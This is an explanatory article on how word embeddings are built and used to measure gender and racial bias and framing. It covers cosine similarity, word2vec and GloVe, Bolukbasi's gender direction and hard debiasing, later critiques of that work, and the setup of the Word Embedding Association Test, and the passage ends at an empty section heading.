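# Word-embedding association tests as measures of bias and framing in text

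## What do word embeddings record, and what do bias and framing mean?

A word embedding is a set of vectors, one for each word in a vocabulary, that a computer program learns from the contexts in which the words occur. Each vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Engineers developed embeddings for tasks such as document search and question answering, but since 2016 researchers have also used them as measuring instruments. They reason that if women's names lie closer than men's names to words for family life, then the texts, or the society that produced them, associate women with family. The best-known of these instruments is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. Other researchers use the same distances to study framing, the way a text stresses some aspects of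 an issue over others.

How much such a measurement can tell anyone depends on what goes into the vectors.

### Counting neighbours

The idea behind word embeddings dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that synonyms like *oculist* and *eye-doctor* tend to occur near the same words. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this link between a word's surroundings and its meaning the distributional hypothesis. They illustrate it with *ongchoi* (water spinach), a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess without a definition that it is a leafy green.

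A program can do something similar by counting. It takes a window, say four words to either side, moves it through a collection of texts (a corpus), and notes how often each word falls near each other word. Here is a small corner of the table that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
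| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. Researchers usually compare two rows by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products to get the dot product, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

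For *cherry* and *information*, the dot product is 442 × 5 + 8 × 3,982 + 2 × 3,325 = 40,716. The vectors' lengths are about 442.1 and 5,187.7. Dividing the dot product by the product of these lengths, about 2.29 million, gives a cosine of 0.018. The same calculation for *digital* and *information* gives 0.996. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Counts cannot be negative, so cosines between vectors of raw counts are always between 0 and 1.

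Cosine divides by vector length because frequent words have long vectors, which would otherwise dominate every comparison. *Strawberry* appears near *pie* only 60 times and *cherry* 442 times, yet the cosine between their rows is above 0.999.

The cosine between two rows compares the words' neighbours, so it can be high for words that never share a sentence. *Wrote* often occurs next to *book*, but its neighbours are similar to those of *said*, whether or not the two occur together. A bias score built from cosines is therefore not a count of sentences that link a group with a trait. The score also depends on the width of the window, because a narrow window favours words of the same type and a wide one favours words from the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, with a window of two words to either side,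 but *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* with a window of five.

### From counts to learned vectors

A full table of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and most of its cells are zero. In the 2010s, two methods became standard for replacing these long rows with short ones, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Most early work on bias used the vectors these methods produced.

A team at Google published the first, word2vec. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The same group added the training method that became standard, negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues. It sets the program a guessing game. Every word starts with a random vector. When the program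 meets *apricot* next to *jam* in running text, it takes the pair as a true example and draws a few random words, perhaps *aardvark*, to make false ones. It then estimates the probability that a word with vector c is a real neighbour of a word with vector w:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

The larger the dot product, the closer this gets to 1. After each guess the program shifts *apricot* a little towards *jam* and a little away from *aardvark*. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per true neighbour work well for small corpora and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. When training ends, the researcher no longer needs the guesses and keeps the vectors.

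No table of counts appears anywhere in this procedure, but one is hidden in it. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec in effect compresses a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the relation as

w · c ≈ PMI(w, c) − log n

where n is the number of random words per true neighbour. Take two words that occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. Their PMI is log 8, or about 2.08, and with five random words the dot product should come out near 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47.

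GloVe, the other method, starts from the counts openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that meaning shows up best in ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, and they used *ice* and *steam* to make the point. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio was 0.085. *Water*, which goes with both, had a ratio of 1.36, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. To build such ratios into the geometry, GloVe looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

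w · c + b(w) + b(c) ≈ log X(w, c)

where X is the number of times the two words occur together and each b is a correction for the individual word. The fit gives rare pairs less say, because their counts are noisy. A pair that occurs 100 times or more gets full weight, and a pair that occurs once gets about 3 per cent of it.

As a result, differences between vectors also carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for *Madrid*, subtracted *Spain*, added *France*, and found that the nearest word, excluding those three, was *Paris*. Without that exclusion, one of the three would often be nearest. The gender direction, a line in the vector space along which pairs such as *she* and *he* differ most, depends on this property, as do the axes between opposite words used in framing analysis.

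Word vectors record a lot about which words occur together but very little about who did what to whom. For measuring bias, that omission is at least as important as what the vectors record. Mikolov and colleagues named indifference to word order as an inherent limitation of word representations. For example, if the window covers the whole sentence, word2vec gets exactly the same word pairs from "the nurse corrected the doctor" and "the doctor corrected the nurse".

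Word2vec and GloVe both produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. The vector for *mouse* therefore mixes the words that appear near it when it means the rodent with those that appear near it when it means the computer device. Contextual embeddings, which come from language models such as BERT, give a word a new vector in each sentence, so the two senses of *mouse* can have different vectors. Researchers measuring bias can compute a score from static embeddings with only a list of words, but with contextual embeddings they must first decide which sentences to put the words in.

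### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT takes its design and most of its name from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that times people as they sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. Suppose you must say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female ones, while also sorting names. The task is easy if you also say "hello" to male names and "goodbye" to female ones. If the rule for names is reversed, you will slow down or make mistakes, because you already associate male faces with male names and female faces with female names.

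The test uses two keys and five steps. In the race version, participants first sort names such as *Latonya* and *Meredith* into Black and White. Next they sort words such as *lucky* and *poison* into pleasant and unpleasant. In the third step they do both sorts at once, with one key for Black names and pleasant words and the other for White names and unpleasant words. The fourth step swaps the keys for the names, and the fifth repeats the combined task with the new pairing, so that White names share a key with pleasant words. The score is the difference in speed between the two combined tasks. Greenwald and colleagues began with less charged material, asking 32 students to sort flowers from insects and musical instruments from weapons. The test detected the near-universal preferences they expected. It also detected a preference for White over Black among White participants who described themselves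 as unprejudiced.

Researchers dispute what that difference in speed measures. Greenwald and colleagues intended it to measure implicit attitudes, evaluations that influence people's actions without their awareness. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that the test measures anything distinct from what people report about themselves. Vianello and Bar-Anan fitted a different statistical model to the same data and found that the test improved the prediction of behaviour. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, concluded that strong evidence of such unawareness is scarce. Replication Index, in *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), objected that a recent joint project between the test's supporters and sceptics included no critic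 with psychometric training. Given this dispute, even close agreement between WEAT and IAT results cannot by itself show that word vectors contain hidden attitudes.

### What researchers mean by bias

Some of the confusion in this literature arises because researchers use the word "bias" for quite different things. In its weakest sense, bias is a statistical association with one set of words more than another. Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, found that in one GloVe embedding *food* had a cosine of 0.43 with *savory* and 0.16 with *unsavory*. This bias harms nobody, but *food* appears so often in restaurant reviews that it would have made every review look a little more favourable, so they removed the word before scoring.

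A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group. Caliskan and colleagues found that African-American names such as *Leroy* and *Shaniqua* were closer to unpleasant words than European-American names were, which is plainly a bias in both the statistical and the social sense. Jurafsky and Martin class it as a representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a group. Occupations are harder to judge. The closeness of women's names to *librarian* may reflect a belief about what work suits women, or the fact that many librarians have been women. Garg and colleagues found that such cosines follow the actual share of women in occupations across the twentieth century. The cosine alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so deciding whether it amounts to a stereotype takes knowledge from outside the embedding.

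As an example of an unfair outcome for people, Jurafsky and Martin describe a system that searches for programmers to hire and ranks documents with women's names lower. They call this an allocational harm because the system distributes jobs or credit unequally. The example is hypothetical, which is typical of the early discussion. Researchers now separate intrinsic measures of bias, which are based on a model's vectors, from extrinsic ones, which are based on unequal results in a task the model performs. Whether intrinsic measures predict extrinsic ones is an empirical question.

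For a news outlet, "bias" usually means slant, a steady lean towards one side in what the outlet covers and how. Kwak and colleagues define a related but narrower "microframe bias" as the average lean of a text's words along an axis between two opposites, such as *legal* and *illegal*. A newspaper that covers immigration mainly through arrests and court cases could lean towards *illegal* on this measure whatever its editors think of immigrants.

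### Framing

Under a definition that goes back to Robert Entman's 1993 article, framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, in a way that favours one understanding over another. Kwak and colleagues illustrate this with two news stories about poverty, one focused on people who worked hard and succeeded and the other on national policies that failed. According to research by Shanto Iyengar that they cite, readers of the first kind of story become more likely to blame poor people for their poverty, while readers of the second tend to blame the government or other systematic causes.

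Neither story has to contain a false statement or an unkind word about the poor, so framing is hard to catch with tools built to detect opinion. A sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative, might rate the hard-work story as the more positive of the two and miss the question of blame entirely. Counting which aspects a text emphasizes looks more promising, and researchers brought embeddings into the field for this reason. But Kwak and colleagues concede that researchers have never agreed on how to turn framing into something measurable, and the vagueness of the concept limits how exact any method can be.

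### Three readings of a score

Suppose a researcher trains an embedding on a newspaper's archive and finds that women's names lie closer to words for family life than men's names do. This difference may reflect the archive, the trained model, or the people who wrote the articles, and evidence for one of these interpretations is not enough to establish the others.

If the score is read as a fact about the archive, it implies that women appear in family contexts more than men do in the articles. A researcher can check this against the counts and the passages behind them. The researcher must also rule out accidents of training, because word2vec starts from random vectors and a few documents can shift the result. Jurafsky and Martin advise training many embeddings on resampled sets of documents and averaging the scores.

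As a description of the model, the score needs no further evidence, because it is calculated directly from the model's vectors. But the model may differ from the text it learned from. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the embedding than in the statistics of that text. Showing that the model will treat women unfairly also requires testing it in use, on comparable cases involving women and men.

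The largest inference is from the text to what its writers think. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, state the assumption behind it, that the similarity between words in people's language represents the associations in their minds. They doubt that WEAT can separate what people deliberately express from what they hold without awareness. They also note that "This rose is not beautiful at all" puts a flower beside a pleasant word while disparaging it, so their own method scored the sentiment of whole sentences. In English Wikipedia, sentences that named the two groups outright favoured African Americans over European Americans, which they interpreted as explicit bias. Sentences with typical first names favoured European Americans, which they interpreted as implicit bias. This interpretation is bold, because an encyclopedia sentence about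 a man called Leroy mostly reports what happened to him, and the editor who wrote it may have had no feelings about the name. The newspaper's reporters are in a similar position, because they quote other people and cover events they did not choose. The researcher would have to ask or test them to learn what they think of women and family life.

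## How does the Bolukbasi method find a gender direction?

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) at Boston University and Microsoft Research proposed measuring gender in an embedding along a single line. They worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which has 300 numbers per word. They remarked that one might have hoped for little bias in it because many of the writers were professional journalists.

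Bolukbasi et al. measure gender associations in the embedding rather than by counting which words occur together, because writers tend to leave the expected case unsaid. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a count would make nursing look like a man's job. In the embedding, however, *nurse* lies closer to *female* than to *male*.

Bolukbasi et al. started with the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped long ones and any with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They also scaled every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two word vectors equals their cosine.

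### Ten pairs, one line

A difference between the distance from *nurse* to *woman* and the distance from *nurse* to *man* suggests bias. Closeness to *woman* alone proves little, since all three words refer to people and *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*. Subtracting one word vector from another captures the difference. The vector *she* − *he* points from *he* towards *she*, and if the word vectors have unit length, its dot product with *nurse* equals the cosine of *nurse* with *she* minus the cosine of *nurse* with *he*.

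A single pair is a noisy guide, however, because its words can have other uses. *Man* also appears in "oh man!" and "man the station", and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, is also a verb used of regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*. To check the pairs, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to suggest words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*, or by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then used each pair to predict a word's gender, based on which member of the pair was closer to the word. *She–he* correctly classified 92 per cent of the definitional words and 89 per cent of the stereotypical ones. No pair scored below 75 per cent on either list.

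The ten difference vectors do not point in quite the same direction. To find what they share, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the difference vectors, the first principal component is the vector g of length 1 that makes

(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

as large as possible. This g is the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that it accounted for most of the variance among the ten differences, far more than any other component, whereas ten random vectors showed only a gentle decline from one component to the next. They concluded, as a hypothesis, that g captures gender in the embedding. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated this kind of analysis and put the first component's share at about 48 per cent, with nearly 80 per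 cent for the first five together. On those figures, about half of the variation between men's and women's words lies off the line.

### Separating *king* from *programmer*

*King* should lie closer to *he* than to *she*, because a king is male by definition. A bias score therefore needs a list of words that ought to be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues built this list by identifying gender-specific words and treating all others as neutral. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as *female*, *brother* and *wife*, and selected 218 gender-specific words from the results by hand. A classifier trained on these words then identified 6,449 gender-specific entries among the embedding's three million.

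The researchers classified clothing words as gender-neutral, reasoning that people of every gender wear any kind of garment, but classified *feminism*, *viagra* and *ballerina* as gender-specific. They called the choice subjective and thought it should ideally suit the application.

### DirectBias, and what 0.08 means

With g and a set N of neutral words in hand, the score for direct bias is an average:

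DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over the words w in N, and |N| is the number of words in N. The exponent c sets how strictly the score measures bias. At c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine between the words and g. At c = 0, any word with the slightest overlap with g counts as fully biased, which might suit a college admissions system where even a small preference is unacceptable. For 327 occupation words and c = 1, DirectBias was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction.

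The occupations' average absolute cosine of 0.08 is about 1.7 times what randomly pointing vectors would give. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees to g, but in 300 dimensions nearly every pair of directions is close to a right angle. A random vector would have an average absolute cosine of about √(2 / (300π)), or 0.046. This baseline is rough, since real word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. The average absolute cosine also doesn't show which way the words lean, or whether all 327 lean a little or a few lean heavily.

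The DirectBias score also depends on how many dimensions the embedding has. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different dimensions on the same sample of Wikipedia and found that DirectBias fell towards zero as the dimensions increased. Cosines between arbitrary words shrink in the same way. The number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of corpus did, and changing it altered where Twitter ranked among the corpora. The order of the occupations was more stable, at least from 128 dimensions upwards. DirectBias is therefore more useful for ranking words within one embedding, or for comparing embeddings with identical settings, than as an absolute measure of sexism.

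That makes some published comparisons doubtful. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) reports a DirectBias of 0.03 for ELMo, an early model that produces contextual embeddings, and presents it next to the 0.08 as evidence of less bias. But the two figures come from different models and different texts. In the same study, stereotyped occupations clustered more strongly by gender in ELMo than in static embeddings.

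A deeper problem is that g itself can fail to capture gender. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that DirectBias can give the maximum score to a neutral word and zero to a biased one. In a two-dimensional version of their example, *she* is at (1, 2), *he* at (−1, −2), *woman* at (1, −2) and *man* at (−1, 2). Both women's words are on the right and both men's words are on the left, so the gender axis is horizontal. But the points spread further vertically, so PCA picks the vertical axis. A word pointing straight up is as close to *man* as to *she*, and on average no closer to women's words than to men's, yet its DirectBias is 1. A word pointing right is closer to both women's words than to the men's, yet its DirectBias is 0.

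Real embeddings may be less extreme, but something similar happened in BERT. When Schröder and colleagues used 25 gender pairs, the first component mostly reflected two of them, which differed a lot from the rest. They advise checking how well g aligns with each pair's difference before relying on it. This check is especially important because scores can shift with the choice of seed words.

### Why *receptionist* is close to *softball*

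DirectBias covers only a word's relation to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted to catch associations between two neutral words that arise because both lean the same way, and they called these indirect bias. They split each vector w into the part along g, which is w_g = (w · g)g, and the remainder w⊥ = w − w_g. Their measure β is the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender part does:

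β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| × |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

For example, suppose two words have unit vectors with a cosine of 0.30 and components of 0.4 and 0.3 along g. The gender components contribute 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the dot product, which leaves 0.18. With those components removed, the vectors have lengths of about 0.917 and 0.954, so the cosine between them is 0.18 / (0.917 × 0.954), or about 0.206. β is then (0.30 − 0.206) / 0.30, or about 31 per cent.

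In the paper's own example, the researchers subtracted *football* from *softball* and ranked the occupations along the resulting direction. The five nearest the softball end are below, with the β between each one and *softball*.

| Occupation | Share of similarity due to g |
|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% |
| bookkeeper | 20% |
| receptionist | 67% |
| registered nurse | 29% |
| waitress | 35% |

Removing the gender direction g barely changes the similarity between *pitcher* and *softball*, which are related because pitchers play the game. (β falls below zero when the gender parts contribute almost nothing, because rescaling the remainders to length 1 raises the cosine slightly.) Receptionists have no such connection with softball, and removing g takes away two thirds of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. This suggests that the two words are close mainly because both lean towards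 women. For *football*, β was 2 per cent with *footballer* and 31 per cent with *businessman*.

The 67 per cent is a share of the cosine similarity between the two words, which may itself be small. If g captures something besides gender, β includes that in the gender share, and if part of the gender association lies elsewhere in the space, β leaves it out. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that there was no ground truth to test β against.

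### What the crowd workers thought

The researchers did check direct bias against human judgments. Ten US workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and the researchers compared these ratings with the occupation's position on the simple *she–he* line, rather than on g. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.51. The positions broadly matched the workers' ratings, but with many exceptions.

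Bolukbasi et al. also ranked the occupations in a GloVe embedding of web pages, and that ranking correlated with the word2vec one at 0.81, so the pattern does not come from one algorithm or one news archive. The word2vec ranking correlated less with people's ratings, at 0.51. Ratings from only ten workers are noisy, which would lower that correlation, but the embeddings may also share something other than stereotype, such as the actual numbers of women and men in each job.

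### Generating analogies

The best-known evidence in the paper is its analogies, and most of them came from a program that took only two words as input, *she* and *he*. The program went through pairs of words x and y and scored each by how nearly its difference ran parallel to that of *she* and *he*:

S(x, y) = cos(*she* − *he*, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps the two words related. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that without it, the best feminine partner for the vast majority of words is *her*. For vectors of length 1, a distance of at most 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees.

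Ten workers judged whether each of the 150 top-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They found 72 appropriate, including *sister–brother* and *queen–king*, and 29 stereotyped, including *sewing–carpentry* and *nurse–surgeon*. All ten called *midwife–doctor* a stereotype. The paper gives the threshold as five votes out of ten, but its appendix lists 29 pairs with six or more stereotype votes and 38 with five or more. The two labels could also overlap. For *hairdresser–barber*, six workers found the analogy appropriate and five found it stereotyped.

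### "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor"

The analogy in the paper's title came from the standard solver used in the *Madrid* and *Paris* example, not from this program. That solver, which is not allowed to return an input word, gives *homemaker* for *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman*. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that this rule prevents the solver from completing "man is to doctor as woman is to X" with *doctor*, even if that is the fair answer. They removed the rule and reran the famous queries on the Google News embedding.

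| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : X | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

The query is a poor test of bias whether or not the solver may return its input words, so the right-hand column does not prove fairness. The step from *man* to *woman* is usually too short to leave the neighbourhood of *doctor*, so a biased embedding would also return *doctor* when inputs are allowed. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed inputs on a standard set of analogies that mostly have nothing to do with social groups, such as *debug* to *debugging*, and the solver returned its starting word in 93 per cent of cases.

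Even a sensible-looking answer can be ambiguous. *Gynecologist* may reflect an idea about which doctors are women, or the fact that a gynecologist's patients are women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced *woman* with *dog*, they got *veterinarian*, which clearly reflects the patients.

The 2016 paper's title analogy therefore loses most of its value as evidence, as does the claim that a father is to a doctor as a mother is to a nurse. *Homemaker* was only the nearest word left after the solver had discarded the obvious answer. The finding that *nurse* became *physician* after debiasing has the same weakness, because the solver could not return *doctor*.

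The 150 generated pairs are better evidence, though still imperfect. Nobody chose *doctor* as a query, and *sewing* does differ from *carpentry* in roughly the way *she* differs from *he*. But this program cannot pair a word with itself either, because the difference, and therefore the score, would be zero. It also searches for the most gendered pairs, so the figure of 29 out of 150 doesn't measure how common stereotypes are in the embedding as a whole. The results also depend on the program's settings. Nissim and colleagues used the same formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X" and got *midwife* with the original settings, *nurse* with a slightly tighter distance limit, *doctors* with an even tighter one, and *gynecologist* with a larger vocabulary.

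The dispute does not affect the occupation rankings, DirectBias or β, because none of them involves searching for a nearest word, and a neutral occupation can score zero. These projections are the part of the method worth keeping, even if the analogy in the paper's title proves invalid.

### Hard debiasing

Having found a direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove it, with a procedure now known as hard debiasing. Its first step, neutralize, takes every word on the neutral list, subtracts the part along g, and scales what remains back to length 1:

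w → (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|

The other step, equalize, deals with pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It averages the two vectors and removes g from the average, which gives a shared remainder ν. It then places the two words symmetrically on either side:

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

After the change, *grandmother* and *grandfather* differ only in gender. *Babysit* used to be much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather* and is now equally close to both, but *grandfather* also loses its legal sense. A softer version of the algorithm preserves more of these distinctions but was less effective at removing stereotypes.

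After hard debiasing, the share of generated analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The embedding still scored 57.0 per cent on a standard analogy test and did almost as well as before on tests of word similarity. *Receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* came in, although *bookkeeper* stayed.

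Most of the fall from 19 to 6 per cent follows from the algebra, so it is less impressive than it looks. Once the algorithm has equalized *she* and *he*, the difference between them lies entirely along g. Two neutralized words have no component along g, so neither does their difference, and the score S for a pair like *nurse–surgeon* is exactly zero. Such a pair can no longer appear on the list, however strongly *nurse* is still associated with words for women's work. This is consistent with the votes in the appendix, where all nine surviving stereotyped pairs, such as *hostess–bartender* and *ballerina–dancer*, include a word from the gender-specific list, which the neutralize step leaves unchanged.

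### Words that still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the debiased embedding without relying on g. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards *she* in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards *he*, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the thousand debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5 per cent of the words.

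They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong original lean and used it to predict the lean of 4,000 others. Finally, for each occupation, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared that count with the occupation's original lean.

| Test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the expected cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% |
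| Correct predictions for unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of occupations' lean with their neighbours' | 0.747 | 0.606 |

So much survived because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity between words. If two words each have a component of 0.2 along g, well above the average of 0.08, the gender direction adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine between them. Removing it hardly changes which words are neighbours. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

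Words can cluster because they share a topic, so not every such closeness is a stereotype. The most male-leaning words included *rookie* and *training camp*, which would sit together in any embedding because both belong to sport. But these clusters still count against the claim that debiasing removed the gender information, because a program that screens job applications could learn to prefer men from a cluster of sporting words just as easily as from the word *he*. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) later turned the clustering into a measure, which counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours have a high β with it.

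In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of removing more than one direction. They trained a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words. They removed the direction it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, no better than chance, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still got 85.0 per cent right. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

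That count depends on how one picks the directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a single projection along the difference between the average female-leaning vector and the average male-leaning vector. It hides gender from linear classifiers as effectively as many rounds of the earlier method, but it also leaves traces that a nonlinear classifier can use, as the earlier method did. Making Bolukbasi's procedure itself nonlinear does not seem to solve this. Vargas and Cotterell tried it in 2020 and found no improvement over the linear version, according to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022).

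Hard debiasing can widen the gender gap in the accuracy of a system that uses the vectors. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a system to guess people's occupations from online biographies. For each occupation, they compared how often it was right about women and about men. The average gap was 0.091 with ordinary GloVe vectors and 0.119 with hard-debiased ones. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, erratic gender components had obscured the clear signal from *she* and *he* until neutralizing removed them. Removing g from every word, including pronouns, and equalizing the gendered pairs gave *she* and *he* the same vector and narrowed the gap to 0.069, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing g from every word without equalizing the pairs gave a gap of 0.103, which is wider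 than with the ordinary vectors.

A score of zero on the gender direction means only that the words have no component along it. The association may persist in the words' distances from one another, where neither DirectBias nor the analogy generator would detect it. A researcher who debiases an embedding along g and then reports a DirectBias near zero has mostly confirmed that the subtraction worked. In 2026, Kresin and colleagues found that removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, another static method. They also measured the same vectors with WEAT, which compares words with lists of other words and doesn't need g. The WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components.

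## How does the Word Embedding Association Test work?

For WEAT, a researcher supplies four lists of words and measures whether two of the lists differ in how close their words are to the words in the other two. Unlike DirectBias, WEAT doesn't need a list of words that ought to be neutral. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the IAT to text by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity and human participants with an embedding. In *FAQ for our Semantics paper*, Bryson (2017) calls the embedding the "subject" of the test.

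Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion words of web pages. The embedding has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words. They used a ready-made embedding instead of training their own so that nobody could suspect them of tuning the vectors to get a result. This also let them look for effects that might turn up in real applications.

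### Four lists and a score

The test uses four lists of words. Lists X and Y hold target words, and lists A and B hold attribute words. In the test of gender and careers, X holds eight men's names, such as *John* and *Kevin*, and Y holds eight women's names, such as *Amy* and *Donna*. A holds career words such as *salary* and *executive*, and B holds family words such as *wedding* and *cousins*.

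The calculation starts with a single target word w. Its association s is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive s means w lies closer to A than to B. Caliskan and Lewis illustrate this with the word *home* in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*. In their diagram, *home* has values of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25 with three male words and 0.78, 0.70 and 0.80 with three female words. The averages are about 0.21 and 0.76, so s is about −0.55 if A is the male list.

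Averaging over lists, like Bolukbasi's use of ten pairs, reduces the effect of words with several meanings, such as *cricket* and *fly* in one test's list of insects or *tank* and *club* in another's list of weapons. Caliskan and colleagues call their lists "small baskets of terms" and took them from earlier psychological studies, usually the study they were trying to reproduce.

They also counted it as an advantage that WEAT needs no algebraic formulation of bias, unlike the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The difference is smaller than it sounds. Schröder and colleagues showed that s can be rewritten as

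s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

where â is the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length 1, and b̂ is the same for B. Every WEAT therefore contains a hidden axis, running from the average of B to the average of A, and s measures how far a word leans along it. With male and female attribute words, this axis is a close relative of the gender direction. The researcher finds it by averaging two lists instead of running PCA on matched pairs.

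To compare the two target sets, the researcher adds up the associations in each and subtracts. This gives the test statistic S, with x running over the words in X and y over the words in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

S grows with the length of the lists, so for reporting Caliskan and colleagues used an effect size, d:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

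A positive d means that the X words lean more towards A than the Y words do. To judge whether a difference of this size could arise from an arbitrary grouping of the same words, they used a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S each time:

p = share of equal splits (X′, Y′) for which S(X′, Y′, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

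The test is one-sided, so a split that gives a large difference in the opposite direction doesn't count. The paper's text describes permuting the attribute words, but in its formula only the target words change places. Will Lowe, who helped design the significance tests according to the paper, follows the formula in the software package *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)*.

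### A test with four target words

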